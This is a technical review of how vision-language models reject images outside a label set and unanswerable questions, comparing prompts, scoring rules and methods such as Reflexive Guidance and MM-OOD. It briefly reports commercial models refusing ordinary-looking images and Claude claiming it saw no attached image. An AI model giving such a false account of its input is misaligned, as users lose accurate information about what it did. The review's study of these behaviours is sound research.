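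The type of unanswerable question in the training data also matters. After training on questions with mismatched answer sets, LLaVA-NeXT-34B rejected 96.1% of such questions but only 46.7% of those with the correct option missing. After training on questions with the correct option missing, it rejected 96.4% of the mismatched questions and 73.9% of those missing the correct option. If this carries over to images outside a label set, training on near outliers would help models reject both near and far ones, but training on far outliers would do little for near ones.

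A near outlier is much like a question with the correct option missing, because the remaining choices are plausible but wrong. A far outlier is closer to a question with a mismatched answer set. The two tasks still differ considerably. An MMBench question has a few options written for its picture, while a label set has 200 fixed names, mostly irrelevant to any one image. MMBench questions also cover relationships, emotions and even program code, as well as what an object is. Miyai and colleagues keep the picture and change the options, whereas an outlier benchmark keeps the list and changes the picture. Their design can therefore check whether a model that fails to notice the correct option is missing would choose that option when it is listed.

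### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

Wang and colleagues asked models questions about videos, first with the right answer among the options and then without it. On the Video-MME question set, none of the 11 models pointed out that the answer was missing more than 2.4% of the time without a hint, and most never did. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it between 7.9% and 40.9% of the time. On a second set, EgoSchema, GPT-4o chose it for 31.0% of the questions, far less often than it rejected outlier pictures. The wrong options in a video question are probably harder to rule out than a long list of mostly unrelated names.

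Models did better on questions they had answered correctly before. The odds of choosing "None of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher for those questions, depending on the model. Together with the published accuracies and detection rates, the odds ratios allow an estimate of how often models rejected in each case:

| Model | Had answered correctly | Had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | about 15% | about 6% |
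| Qwen3-VL-8B | about 23% | about 5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | about 51% | about 24% |

Some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but too few to explain rates of 15% or 23%. InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL usually picked a wrong option even when they had just shown they could find the right one.

Better visual information didn't help either. When Wang and colleagues gave the models more frames of each video, the models answered more of the ordinary questions correctly but detected missing answers less often. To test whether the longer input caused the drop, the researchers repeated the last of eight frames eight times with Gemma3-12B, and detection hardly changed. With 16 different frames, its detection rate under an explicit instruction fell from 24.5% to 18.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra detail makes it easier to match a wrong option to the video. The spider picture may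 be a similar case, since InternVL2-26B could match the web to a listed class.

Comparing each option with the video before answering raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B chose "None of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%. Without this step, the models assigned about as much probability at the output layer to a wrong option as they had to the right one, and almost none to "None of the above". In many cases, uncertainty seems to arise only when the models check the options, so a better output format on its own probably wouldn't reveal it.

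In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) favour the view that models suppress their uncertainty. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, makes exam and document questions unanswerable by masking or blurring pictures, hiding pages, corrupting numbers or rewriting the question. Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 1.2% of the unanswerable exam questions. This rose to 41.7% with a stronger instruction that warned of extreme harm from wrong answers, claimed that the user would go to prison for them, and told the model to write "I Don't Know" if unsure.

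The standard prompt never mentions abstaining, so the jump from 1% to 42% combines the effects of permission and pressure. Kim and colleagues' prompt already gives permission, and InternVL2-26B still accepted most outliers. But pressure may not be necessary, because a specific request to check also helped, as it did with the videos. Sonnet 4.5 abstained from 62.8% of the unanswerable exam questions when the prompt told it to identify what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning left the rate at 1.6%.

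It is unclear how well this applies to outliers, because most of the altered questions in MM-AQA lack evidence, while an outlier picture is intact and only its name is missing from the list. The results by type of alteration suggest that outliers belong with the harder cases. With the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 abstained from 78.5% of the exam questions rewritten to be unanswerable, but from only 26.2% of those with a masked or cropped picture. Outliers resemble the second group because the question makes sense and the picture contains some usable information.

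More evidence that models fail to use what they know comes from *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 41,000 answerable and unanswerable questions about images. To filter the generated questions, Zhu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 whether each could be answered, kept only those on which all three agreed, and then had people check the labels. So o3 had presumably recognised most of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable. Yet when it had to answer them as multiple-choice questions, it scored only 16% to 38% across the five types, on a scale that averages how often a model refuses and how well it justifies its reply. Zhu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, and the human review may have changed some labels.

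Kim and colleagues' own models also accepted far fewer outliers once the list included names the models had suggested for the picture. Recognition still matters, as the video results show, but a model can recognise what is in a picture and choose a listed class anyway.

### The price in wrongly rejected questions

A prompt can raise the rejection rate by making the model reject everything. In Miyai and colleagues' test, the added instruction made CogVLM answer "None of the above" even to most of the ordinary questions, so its dual accuracy was only 3.8%. When Qwen3-VL-8B compared each option with the video, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 67.0% to 63.9%, but its average reply grew from 8 tokens to more than 1,000.

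Madhusudhan and colleagues don't separately report how many questions were wrongly rejected, but the number can be calculated from their published rates. The table gives the results for the 253 unanswerable and 300 answerable exam questions. In the last two rows, a second instance of the model checks each answer and can replace it with "I Don't Know". This second instance is told that wrongly approving an answer is worse than abstaining.

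| Model and prompt | Unanswerable, rejected | Answerable, wrongly rejected | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 1.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, strong instruction | 41.7% | about 5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5, standard | 4.9% | about 1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5, strong instruction | 37.2% | about 11% | 61.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with checker, standard | 82.9% | about 50% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 with checker, standard | 61.7% | about 22% | 53.6% |

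With the strong instruction, Sonnet 4.5 rejected unanswerable questions about nine times as often as answerable ones, so it was not rejecting at random. It wrongly rejected about 14 answerable questions but gave only three fewer correct answers than before, so it would have got most of those 14 wrong anyway. GPT-5 gained less from the instruction and gave about 20 fewer correct answers.

Outliers may be much rarer in practice than in these tests, which makes wrong rejections more important. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 4.5 with the strong instruction would reject 42 of the 100 unanswerable questions and about 42 of the 900 answerable ones. With the checker, it would reject 83 of the unanswerable questions and about 450 of the answerable ones.

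## What happens to refusals, malformed answers and answers off the list?

Unlike CLIP, a generative model doesn't give a usable answer for every image, and Kim and colleagues discarded the replies that broke their rules. The table shows the share of valid responses on the 23,031 ImageNet-200 images and the number of failures of each kind.

| Model | Valid | Class and confidences disagree | Values missing | Wrong format | Image "can't be identified" | Off-list answer | Class listed twice |
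|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-76B | 97.36% | 212 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 353 | 42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.92% | 1,558 | 0 | 0 | 208 | 71 | 22 |
| GLM-4v | 89.00% | 775 | 0 | 0 | 1,419 | 339 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.49% | 105 | 1 | 2 | 3,225 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.39% | 28 | 1 | 0 | 2,550 | 1,940 | 0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 71.63% | 6,533 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.68% | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given |
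| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.46% | 180 | 2,937 | 13,160 | 0 | 7 | 5,857 |

For a few models the counts don't quite add up to the number of invalid responses.

GPT-4o almost never got the format wrong. In 3,225 of its 3,342 invalid responses, it said that it could not identify the image. Kim and colleagues think that commercial models decline to answer when they are unsure or when a picture is inappropriate. For example, all three commercial models refused to answer when shown a picture of underwear, and Claude claimed that it saw no attached image. The open models gave answers for such pictures.

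It is unclear how many of the 3,225 were safety refusals. All the inappropriate pictures that Kim and colleagues found came from SSB-Hard. They write that Claude rarely said it couldn't identify an image except on such pictures, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2,550 cases in their table. SSB-Hard contributes about 12 pictures per category to this sample, so if those cases were all inappropriate pictures, more than 200 of its 980 categories would have to be inappropriate.

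A model that refuses on safety grounds may still have recognised the picture. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) examined the internal states of open models as they declined to answer and found that the visual evidence still influenced them.

Most of the invalid replies from Gemini and LLaVA-v1.6 named one class but gave another the highest confidence, such as answering "goldfinch" while giving junco 99.98. The membership score uses only the confidences, so a tester could still have scored these replies. Counting them would raise the share of usable replies to 98.7% for Gemini and nearly 100% for LLaVA.

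### Shorter lists and better prompts

The long output caused many of the open models' failures. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which requires 11 confidence scores instead of 201, InternVL2-26B's share of valid responses rose from 62.68% to 99.80%, LLaVA-v1.6's from 71.63% to 92.50% and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 0.46% to 72.81%. GPT-4o's share fell from 85.49% to 66.42%. Kim and colleagues suggest that it struggles with low-resolution images, and a shorter list won't help much if a model refuses to process the image.

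They also measured how much the prompt matters, using InternVL2-76B on the smaller sample of 4,170 images. They started with only the task and an explanation of the rejection option, then added the other parts one at a time:

| Prompt | Values missing | Class and confidences disagree | Off-list answer | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and rejection option | 886 | 193 | 201 | 1,280 |
| + sample reply for a familiar image | 731 | 18 | 100 | 849 |
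| + guidelines | 493 | 10 | 128 | 631 |
| + sample reply for an outlier | 34 | 26 | 79 | 147 |

The total in the last row includes eight replies that listed a class twice. Kim and colleagues credit the guidelines with reducing missing values, but the sample reply for an outlier reduced them far more. Missing values were the least serious failure, because the scoring program fills them in with zeros. Excluding missing values, failures fell by 71%, from 394 to 113, instead of by nearly 90%. Most of the remaining failures were off-list answers, although the guidelines forbid them.

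### Which images drop out?

Because Kim and colleagues scored only valid responses, a model that declines the hard images looks better than one that tries them and fails.

They say that failures occur uniformly across the datasets. If so, GPT-4o gave valid responses to 85.49% of familiar images and classified 89.78% of those correctly, which makes

$$0.8549\times 0.8978\approx 76.8\%$$

of all familiar images. OpenCLIP classified 87.41% of them correctly and skipped none. On this assumption, GPT-4o goes from 2 points ahead to almost 11 behind.

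The published counts for the smaller sample contradict the assumption, at least for two of the three models they cover. Kim and colleagues give the number of valid responses in total and on outliers, and the difference is the number on familiar images:

| Model | Familiar images answered | Outliers answered | Accuracy, valid responses only | Accuracy, all familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 308 of 400 (77.0%) | 2,236 of 3,770 (59.3%) | 91.23% | 70.25% |
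| GPT-4o | 374 of 400 (93.5%) | 3,278 of 3,770 (87.0%) | 90.64% | 84.75% |
| InternVL2-76B | 385 of 400 (96.3%) | 3,671 of 3,770 (97.4%) | 89.09% | 85.75% |

GPT-4o failed on 6.5% of familiar images and 13.1% of outliers, so the 76.8% figure is probably too low. Even so, counting every familiar image reverses the order of the three models. InternVL2-26B, the most accurate on its valid responses, becomes the least accurate by 14 points.

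InternVL2-26B also failed almost twice as often on outliers, possibly because it called some of them by their real names, which the rules count as a failure. Kim and colleagues don't break down its failures by type, so this explanation is a guess.

Text models that grade other models' answers also refuse some items. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one such model declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none of the same items. *JudgeSense* treats refusals as not missing at random and adds worst-case bounds to the results on answered items.

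### Rejection, error or missing value?

Since GPT-4o and InternVL2-26B fail more often on outliers, an unusable reply from either is weak evidence that the image is an outlier. Treating it as a rejection would use that evidence. The effect on AUROC follows from the counts above. Let $f$ be the share of familiar images with a valid response, $g$ the same share for outliers, and $A$ the AUROC on valid responses. If every unusable reply gets a score below all valid ones, the AUROC becomes

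$$fgA+f(1-g)+\tfrac12(1-f)(1-g)$$

The first term covers pairs in which the model answered both images. The second covers pairs in which it answered only the familiar image, which therefore scores higher, and the third covers ties between two unanswered images. If an unusable reply instead counts as an error on either kind of image, every pair that contains one scores zero and only $fgA$ remains.

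| Model | Missing value | Rejection | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 85.7% | 73.0% |
| InternVL2-76B | 75.3% | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| InternVL2-26B | 63.1% | 64.8% | 28.8% |

The models' order doesn't change, but GPT-4o's lead over InternVL2-76B shrinks from almost 15 points to 2. Other measures change more. InternVL2-26B rejects 26.9% of the outliers it answers and InternVL2-76B rejects 55.5%, but both reject 57% of all outliers if unusable replies count as rejections. Counting replies this way also raises GPT-4o's FPR@95 from 19.34% to 100%, because it gave valid responses to fewer than 95% of familiar images.

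Counting failures as rejections could also nearly erase GPT-4o's lead over OpenCLIP on the larger sample. Kim and colleagues don't publish the counts needed to repeat the calculation for that sample. But if GPT-4o again failed on outliers twice as often as on familiar images, its AUROC would fall from 88.5% to about 84%, compared with OpenCLIP's 83.5%. The earlier check could not reveal such a drop because it included only the images that GPT-4o had answered.

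Benchmarks score refusals and malformed answers differently. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable answers as errors so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) counts missing, misformatted and overlong answers as abstentions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unusable answers, which has little effect because 99.9% of its multiple-choice answers were usable. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of clinical knowledge, excludes unreadable replies but also reports scores with them counted as wrong, which lowers Claude Fable 5 from 82.2% to 81.0%.

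How to score an unusable reply in outlier detection depends on what happens to the image next. If a person looks at all rejected images, a refusal has the same effect as a rejection and only takes up that person's time. In an automatic system that has to sort every image, a refusal is an error. A study of how well the confidences rank images can reasonably leave refusals out, but it should then report the share of valid responses separately for familiar images and outliers.

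### Answers that are not on the list

An off-list answer is more informative than a refusal because it names something. When Kisel and colleagues gave four models the full list of 1,000 ImageNet names, they replaced each off-list answer with the nearest listed name, using the same matching method as for free naming. They claim to be the first to use the full list, but they overlook *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), whose prompt included all 1,000 names and instructions to guess if unsure and never mention uncertainty. Those instructions might prevent refusals, but they also rule out rejecting an outlier.

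The test used 31,250 ImageNet pictures that annotators had relabelled. For 1,345 of them, the annotators found no correct label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These pictures are outliers by this report's definition, although nobody selected them for that purpose. The table compares how often the models gave off-list answers on the two groups, and shows accuracy against the original ImageNet labels.

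| Model | Off-list, images with a correct class | Off-list, images without one | Accuracy before mapping | Accuracy after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 16.4% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.9% | 24.2% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.1% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

Mapping improves accuracy for every model, most of all for LLaVA-OneVision. But off-list answers were 1.6 to 3.4 times as common on images without a correct class, so mapping also discards a sign that an image is an outlier. That sign is weak on its own. A detector that rejected all off-list answers and accepted the rest would have an AUROC of 56% with GPT-4o and 58% with LLaVA-OneVision. However, the prompt had no rejection option, and a model given one may give off-list answers less often.

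The accuracy figures can't measure this loss because Kisel and colleagues, when scoring against the new labels, count any answer as correct for a picture that has no correct class. This also inflates their count of successful mappings. They report that 554 of GPT-4o's 1,647 off-list answers were mapped to a correct class, but 220 of those answers were for pictures with no correct class. Of the other 1,427 answers, only 334 (23%) were mapped to a correct class.

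Some off-list answers are variants of listed names. Of GPT-4o's off-list answers, 35% were part of a listed name and 3% came from another common version of the ImageNet list. A tester could map these to the listed names and treat the rest as possible rejections, including answers such as "I don't know", which made up 6% of the off-list answers, or about 105 replies.

Those 105 replies account for only 0.3% of the pictures, whereas the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined to identify 14% of the images in Kim and colleagues' test. In *OODBench*, GPT-4o's main results omit at most six items from each of three 6,000-item sets. The tests used different pictures and different prompts, and asking for one name may provoke fewer refusals than asking for 201 confidence scores. GPT-4o's refusal rate in Kim and colleagues' test is therefore a poor guide to how often it would refuse under another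 prompt.

### Can software enforce the format?

Constrained decoding prevents off-list answers by permitting, at each step of generation, only tokens that can still lead to an allowed answer. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) did this by adding a large constant to the logits of those tokens, which was generally impossible with commercial models at the time.

Restricting answers to the label set greatly improved the accuracy of early models. *Language Is Not All You Need* (2023) reports that the vision-language model Kosmos-1 classified 4.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly when it could write anything, and 38.1% when it could write only the 1,000 class names. An answer had to match the class name exactly to count as correct, so much of the gain may have come from the model giving listed names where it would otherwise have written synonyms.

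Newer models benefit less from constrained decoding. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tested it on text classification. On a set of banking questions, it corrected 1.66% of answers from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, but turned 11.59% from right to wrong. For the largest, Gemma 4 31B, neither figure exceeded 0.05% on any of five datasets.

Constrained decoding could do more harm on outliers, because the correct name is never allowed. Suppose a model is about to write "caracal" and its first token is "car". Only "carousel" among the 200 names starts with "car", so the software would force the model to finish that word. Allowing "none of these classes" as an answer doesn't help once the model has written "car". The software would have turned an off-list answer, which at least hints that the image is an outlier, into a hallucinated acceptance.

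Comparing the probabilities of complete names avoids this problem but takes more computation. Kisel and colleagues estimate that, for a list of 1,000 classes, one such method takes 1,000 times as much computation as direct generation.

Another option is to have the model answer with a number that stands for a class. On a sample of 625 pictures, this eliminated GPT-4o's 23 off-list answers and LLaVA-OneVision's 168. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 70.2%, and LLaVA-OneVision's from 42.6% to 7.7%.

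Commercial services can now enforce a schema, a description of the fields a reply must contain, but this doesn't rule out off-list answers or format errors. Kisel and colleagues enforced a schema on GPT-4o's replies and still got off-list answers, evidently because the schema accepted any text as a class name. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested schema enforcement on 115 items with three models. The share of replies that passed its format check rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The accuracy of the extracted values hardly changed.

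The required answer format may also affect the verdict. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that most vision-language models became somewhat better at abstaining from the right questions when they had to reply in JSON, a common format with named fields, even though the prompt didn't mention abstaining. An explicit instruction to abstain helped more.

A schema with 201 required number fields would prevent missing values and duplicate classes. Leaving out the separate field for the predicted class would also prevent disagreement between the class and the confidences. No known study has tried this on outliers. The schema would fix most of Gemini's failures and nearly all of LLaVA-v1.6's, but few of GPT-4o's, since a model that declines to identify an image gives no confidences.

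## Does asking the model to name alternatives first improve detection?

A generative model that labels a donut "bagel" may well have recognised the donut but had no "donut" label to choose. Kim and colleagues' method, Reflexive Guidance, therefore has the model add its own labels before it classifies the image. This raised the AUROC of all three models they tested, and InternVL2-26B performed about as well as a large CLIP model at detection. GPT-4o also gave many more unusable replies with this method.

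### Two prompts per picture

The first prompt contains the picture and instructions to suggest 40 class names, 20 for things that look similar and 20 for things that look dissimilar or belong to other domains. The model must not repeat any listed name and should avoid suggestions that are very similar to each other.

A program then deletes duplicates from the reply, along with any suggestion that matches a listed name character for character. If the model suggested more than 40 names, the program keeps a sample of 40. Otherwise, it uses all the remaining names.

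The second prompt asks for a class and a confidence for every option, as in the basic test, but the suggestions join the 200 listed names and the rejection option. The model now has up to 241 options to rate. The membership score is still the largest softmax value of any listed class. With $C$ listed classes, the rejection option in place $C+1$ and a set $A$ of suggested names, it is

$$S(x)=\max_{1\le i\le C}\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C+1}e^{c_j}+\sum_{a\in A}e^{c_a}}$$

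Kim and colleagues describe a picture of a donut that a model first classified as "bagel", one of the listed classes, and then, with the suggestions, as "chocolate dipped donut". They don't report the confidences, so the ones used here are invented. Under the basic prompt, the model gives 90 to bagel and 10 to the rejection option, and the picture scores almost 1. With the suggestions, it gives 90 to "chocolate dipped donut" and 60 to bagel, and the score falls to about $e^{60-90}$, or $9\times10^{-14}$. Even if bagel's confidence were 85, the score would be only 0.007.

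The method works because the first prompt excludes names on the label list. The suggestions may therefore include an outlier's own name, but should not include a familiar image's. The model also only has to choose one name over another, without rejecting anything.

The rejection option remains useful when the model's suggestions don't include the correct label. GPT-4o first labelled an image of a yellowhammer, a small yellow bird, as "goldfinch". It then suggested oriole, bunting, sparrow and other birds, but not yellowhammer, and chose "none of these classes".

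The 20 dissimilar names probably contribute little. GPT-4o suggested the same ones, including umbrella, wristwatch, bicycle and electric fan, for a whippet, a yellowhammer and a scaly surface. InternVL2-26B largely failed to separate similar names from dissimilar ones. For a dotted pattern, it listed "cherry red" as similar and "crimson" as dissimilar. Kim and colleagues don't report a run without the dissimilar names, which would have shown whether they help.

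### Results on 4,170 images

Kim and colleagues tested the method on the smaller sample of the ImageNet-200 benchmark. They left out LLaVA-v1.6 and GLM-4v because the method depends on good recognition. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with unweighted averages over the two near sets and the three far sets. The "fixed names" row is a control in which GPT-4o generated the extra names from the class list without seeing any images.

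| Model and prompt | All outliers | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B, basic | 63.11 | 55.41 | 80.54 |
| InternVL2-26B, fixed names | 65.88 | 57.86 | 82.11 |
| InternVL2-26B, Reflexive Guidance | 93.19 | 88.47 | 97.58 |
| InternVL2-76B, basic | 75.30 | 66.96 | 92.99 |
| InternVL2-76B, Reflexive Guidance | 90.60 | 89.50 | 94.23 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 89.85 | 88.12 | 97.10 |
| GPT-4o, Reflexive Guidance | 94.61 | 94.66 | 96.62 |

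Naming alternatives first improves detection mostly on near outliers. GPT-4o gained 6.5 points on near outliers and lost half a point on far ones, where it had little room to improve. InternVL2-26B improved on both and overtook the larger model in its family.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o was about level with a large CLIP model. Its new average of 94.66% on near outliers is about five points above the best zero-shot CLIP result on the full benchmark (89.43%). The best CLIP detectors are still slightly ahead on far outliers. GPT-4o's figures cover only its valid responses.

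The models also placed far fewer outliers in a listed class. The share of outliers that they rejected or gave a suggested name rose from 26.88% to 89.13% for InternVL2-26B, from 55.54% to 91.07% for InternVL2-76B and from 83.92% to 95.97% for GPT-4o. The counts behind the 89.13% can't all be right, because they and the total number of valid responses imply 618 familiar images, but the sample has only 400. The percentage is still plausible, since InternVL2-26B's FPR@95 fell to 10.27%.

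Kim and colleagues also compared the prompts on the 1,430 images for which all three models gave valid responses. On these images, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 88.62% to 93.90%, and the InternVL2 models improved by 16 and 29 points. The improvement therefore does not come from differences in which images the models answered.

### Do the names have to come from the picture?

The control, which used a fixed list of names, improved InternVL2-26B's AUROC by less than 3 points, compared with 30 for Reflexive Guidance. GPT-4o's fixed list of 40 names included lynx, walrus, motorcycle and windmill. It also happened to include "caracal", an outlier class in NINCO, but it couldn't cover more than a thousand kinds of outlier. Given an image of a dotted texture, InternVL2-26B chose "scarf" under the basic prompt, "none of these classes" with the fixed names and "polka dot" with names it had suggested itself.

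Fixed names can also lead the model to mislabel familiar images. In the control, which used fixed names, the model's accuracy fell from 91.23% to 89.58%, and it labeled a hammerhead shark "swordfish", one of those names. It labeled the hammerhead correctly when it used its own suggestions.

The control also helps with a flaw in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues say the second prompt differs from the basic one only in the added classes, but the version they print also has one sample reply instead of two, and they had found earlier that models tend to imitate a single sample. The control used the same format, so the change in format and the fixed names together account for only 2.8 points.

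The control supports taking the names from the picture when there is room for only 40. Names made up from text may still be useful when there is room for more, since a CLIP detector can compare a picture with thousands of them using very little computation.

### Lost familiar images and lost replies

| Model and prompt | Valid responses | Accuracy | FPR@95 | Outliers accepted when 90% of familiar images pass |
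|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B, basic | 61.01% | 91.23% | 73.12% | 73.12% |
| InternVL2-26B, Reflexive Guidance | 86.14% | 93.53% | 10.27% | 10.24% |
| InternVL2-76B, basic | 97.26% | 89.09% | 44.46% | 44.46% |
| InternVL2-76B, Reflexive Guidance | 95.80% | 90.93% | 64.36% | 8.92% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 87.58% | 90.64% | 19.34% | 15.62% |
| GPT-4o, Reflexive Guidance | 79.57% | 91.59% | 25.66% | 4.02% |

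FPR@95 got worse for the two stronger detectors, although their AUROC improved. FPR@95 can change sharply when a few familiar images move into or out of the listed classes, and the method did move some. InternVL2-76B placed 341 familiar images in the right class, compared with 343 with the basic prompt. If its scores are still nearly all 0 or 1, its calibration error implies that it placed about 6 in a wrong listed class, down from 23, and 28 outside the list, up from 19.

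Those 28 are more than 7% of the familiar images it answered, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts most outliers. A user who can tolerate rejecting 10% of familiar images gets a much better detector than before, as the last column shows.

The same shift explains why InternVL2-76B's confidence scores look much better on familiar images. Its expected calibration error fell from 5.97% to 1.54%, and its AURC (multiplied by 1,000) fell from 79.87 to 9.28. Many images it would have misnamed with full confidence now get confidence scores near zero, which neither measure penalises heavily.

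GPT-4o's loss of valid responses is more serious. Based on the published counts, it answered about 312 of the 400 familiar images, down from 374, and 3,006 of the 3,770 outliers, down from 3,278. Its accuracy rose slightly on the images it answered, but its correct answers fell from about 85% to 71% of all 400 familiar images.

If every unusable reply counts as a rejection, Reflexive Guidance lowers GPT-4o's AUROC instead of raising it, from 85.7% with the basic prompt to 76.9%. InternVL2-76B still improves, from 73.1% to 85.4%. This calculation isn't possible for InternVL2-26B because its counts are inconsistent, but its gain is probably real because its share of valid responses rose by 25 points.

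Kim and colleagues don't break down GPT-4o's new failures. One likely cause is that the model now has two chances to decline each picture, and if it suggests nothing in the first reply, the second prompt has no names to add. A system could then fall back on the basic prompt, though it is unclear how many replies this would fix.

### Ambiguous labels or competing names?

Kim and colleagues deny that the higher FPR@95 is a drawback of their method. They attribute it to a small group of familiar images whose labels describe them poorly or name only one of several objects. A strong model generates a better label for such an image and then chooses it with high confidence.

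Some of the examples support this. One picture labelled "bee" mainly shows a plant that resembles a cactus. For a picture labelled "chimpanzee", GPT-4o suggested toys, statues and figurines, and settled on "monkey figurine" with a confidence of 95. The label "chimpanzee" is questionable if the picture shows a toy.

A second possible explanation for other examples is that the suggestions compete with a correct label. The program removes only exact matches, so synonyms, parts and narrower names of a listed class stay among the options and count as outlier classes. GPT-4o called a grand piano "grand piano mechanism". It gave "kayaking gear" a confidence of 100 for a picture labelled "canoe". For a wheelbarrow, it gave 90 to both "wheelbarrow" and "wheel", and its suggestions also included the synonym "garden barrow".

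The first prompt makes such names likely. When the picture shows a wheelbarrow, the model has to give 20 similar names other than the right one, so it gives parts and near-synonyms. The softmax then magnifies small differences. The tie between "wheelbarrow" and "wheel" gives the picture a score of 0.5, but if "wheel" had received 95, the score would have been 0.007.

Kim and colleagues' main evidence for their explanation is that the share of accepted outliers falls sharply when only 90% of familiar images have to pass. This shows that the problem affects a small group of images but not what is wrong with them, because competing names that affected 7% of familiar images would produce the same pattern.

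The results on the 1,430 shared images are further evidence that the labels alone don't explain the drop in performance. On those images, GPT-4o's FPR@95 rose from 19.50% to 36.61% with the suggestions, and its accuracy on familiar images fell from 93.85% (168 of 179) to 92.18% (165 of 179). The labels were the same under both prompts, so the suggestions led GPT-4o to change at least three answers that had matched the labels. Three is a small number, and those labels may have been doubtful.

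Both explanations are probably partly right. The difference matters less for a user than for the benchmark, since someone who lists "canoe" presumably wants a picture of a canoe trip to be accepted even if "kayaking gear" describes it well.

Two simple tests could separate the explanations, but no known study has run either. People could inspect the 20 to 30 familiar images that each of the stronger models placed outside the list. Or a program could use WordNet to delete suggestions that are synonyms, parts or kinds of a listed class, then repeat the second prompt.

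A stricter filter would also remove some correct suggestions, because some of the benchmark's outliers are almost kinds of a listed class. One outlier is labeled "boar", which can mean a male pig, and "pig" is on the list. GPT-4o suggested both "boar" and "wild boar" for it but still chose "pig", with a confidence of 95. The benchmark counts this as a hallucinated acceptance, and deleting "boar" from the suggestions would make that error more likely.

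### The cost of a second prompt

Kim and colleagues estimate that Reflexive Guidance takes 1.14 times as much computation as the basic prompt, assuming the model processes the image only once and reuses the result for the second prompt. For InternVL2-76B, Reflexive Guidance adds about 1,050 tokens per image, 917 of them from the first prompt.

That leaves about 130 tokens for writing 40 names and none for rating them. If each confidence takes as many tokens as in the basic prompt, 40 more would take nearly 400. The estimate may still be right, because the second prompt, as printed, repeats the class list less often than the basic one.

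Asking GPT-4o to name alternatives first raised the reported cost for the 4,170 images from $73 to $107, or about 2.6 cents per image. The cost was 1.47 times as high because the researchers sent the two prompts separately and paid for each image twice. They suggest combining both steps in one prompt but didn't test it.

### Methods that leave the decision to CLIP

*Vision Also You Need* followed *Reflexive Guidance* in January 2026. Its method, MM-OOD, also uses a multimodal model to propose outlier classes from images, but CLIP ViT-B/16 makes the final decision, and the generative model is never given the test image.

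For near outliers, MM-OOD selects the picture of each listed class whose CLIP embedding is closest to the class average, and gives it to LLaVA-1.5 with the class name. LLaVA then generates the names of things that look similar but belong to other classes. For "husky dog", the sample answer in the prompt lists gray wolf, black stone and red panda. This step needs pictures of every listed class, which a user with only a list of names may not have.

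Pictures of familiar classes worked poorly for far outliers because LLaVA's suggestions stayed too close to those classes. The far branch therefore uses language models to propose outlier names, given the class list, and selects one that is very unlike the listed classes. Stable Diffusion generates an image of it, and LLaVA proposes the final names from that image. A user has to know which kind of outlier to expect or combine the names from both branches.

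CLIP compares the test picture with all the names. With $p_i$ for the softmax share of a listed name and $p_k$ for that of a proposed outlier name, the score is

$$S(x)=\max_i p_i-0.25\,\max_k p_k$$

The table averages results over four far sets of plants, scenes and textures. EOE is an earlier method in which a text-only language model generates the outlier names, but in this comparison LLaVA generates them. Food-101 is a set of 101 dishes.

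| Label set | Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | Maximum concept matching | 99.34% | 2.95% |
| Food-101 | Highest raw similarity | 99.57% | 1.93% |
| Food-101 | EOE | 99.50% | 2.22% |
| Food-101 | MM-OOD | 99.75% | 1.12% |
| ImageNet-1K | EOE | 83.56% | 58.27% |
| ImageNet-1K | MM-OOD | 83.83% | 57.34% |

On Food-101, MM-OOD roughly halves the errors of EOE, but plants and street scenes are so unlike food that every detector does well. On ImageNet-1K, its lead over EOE is only 0.27 points. *Vision Also You Need* reports no other baseline for ImageNet-1K, but Ming and colleagues got an average AUROC of 90.77% on the same kinds of outliers with maximum concept matching, using a CLIP model of the same size and no outlier names. Either the proposed names hurt detection when the label list is long, or the two set-ups differ in some way that the published description omits.

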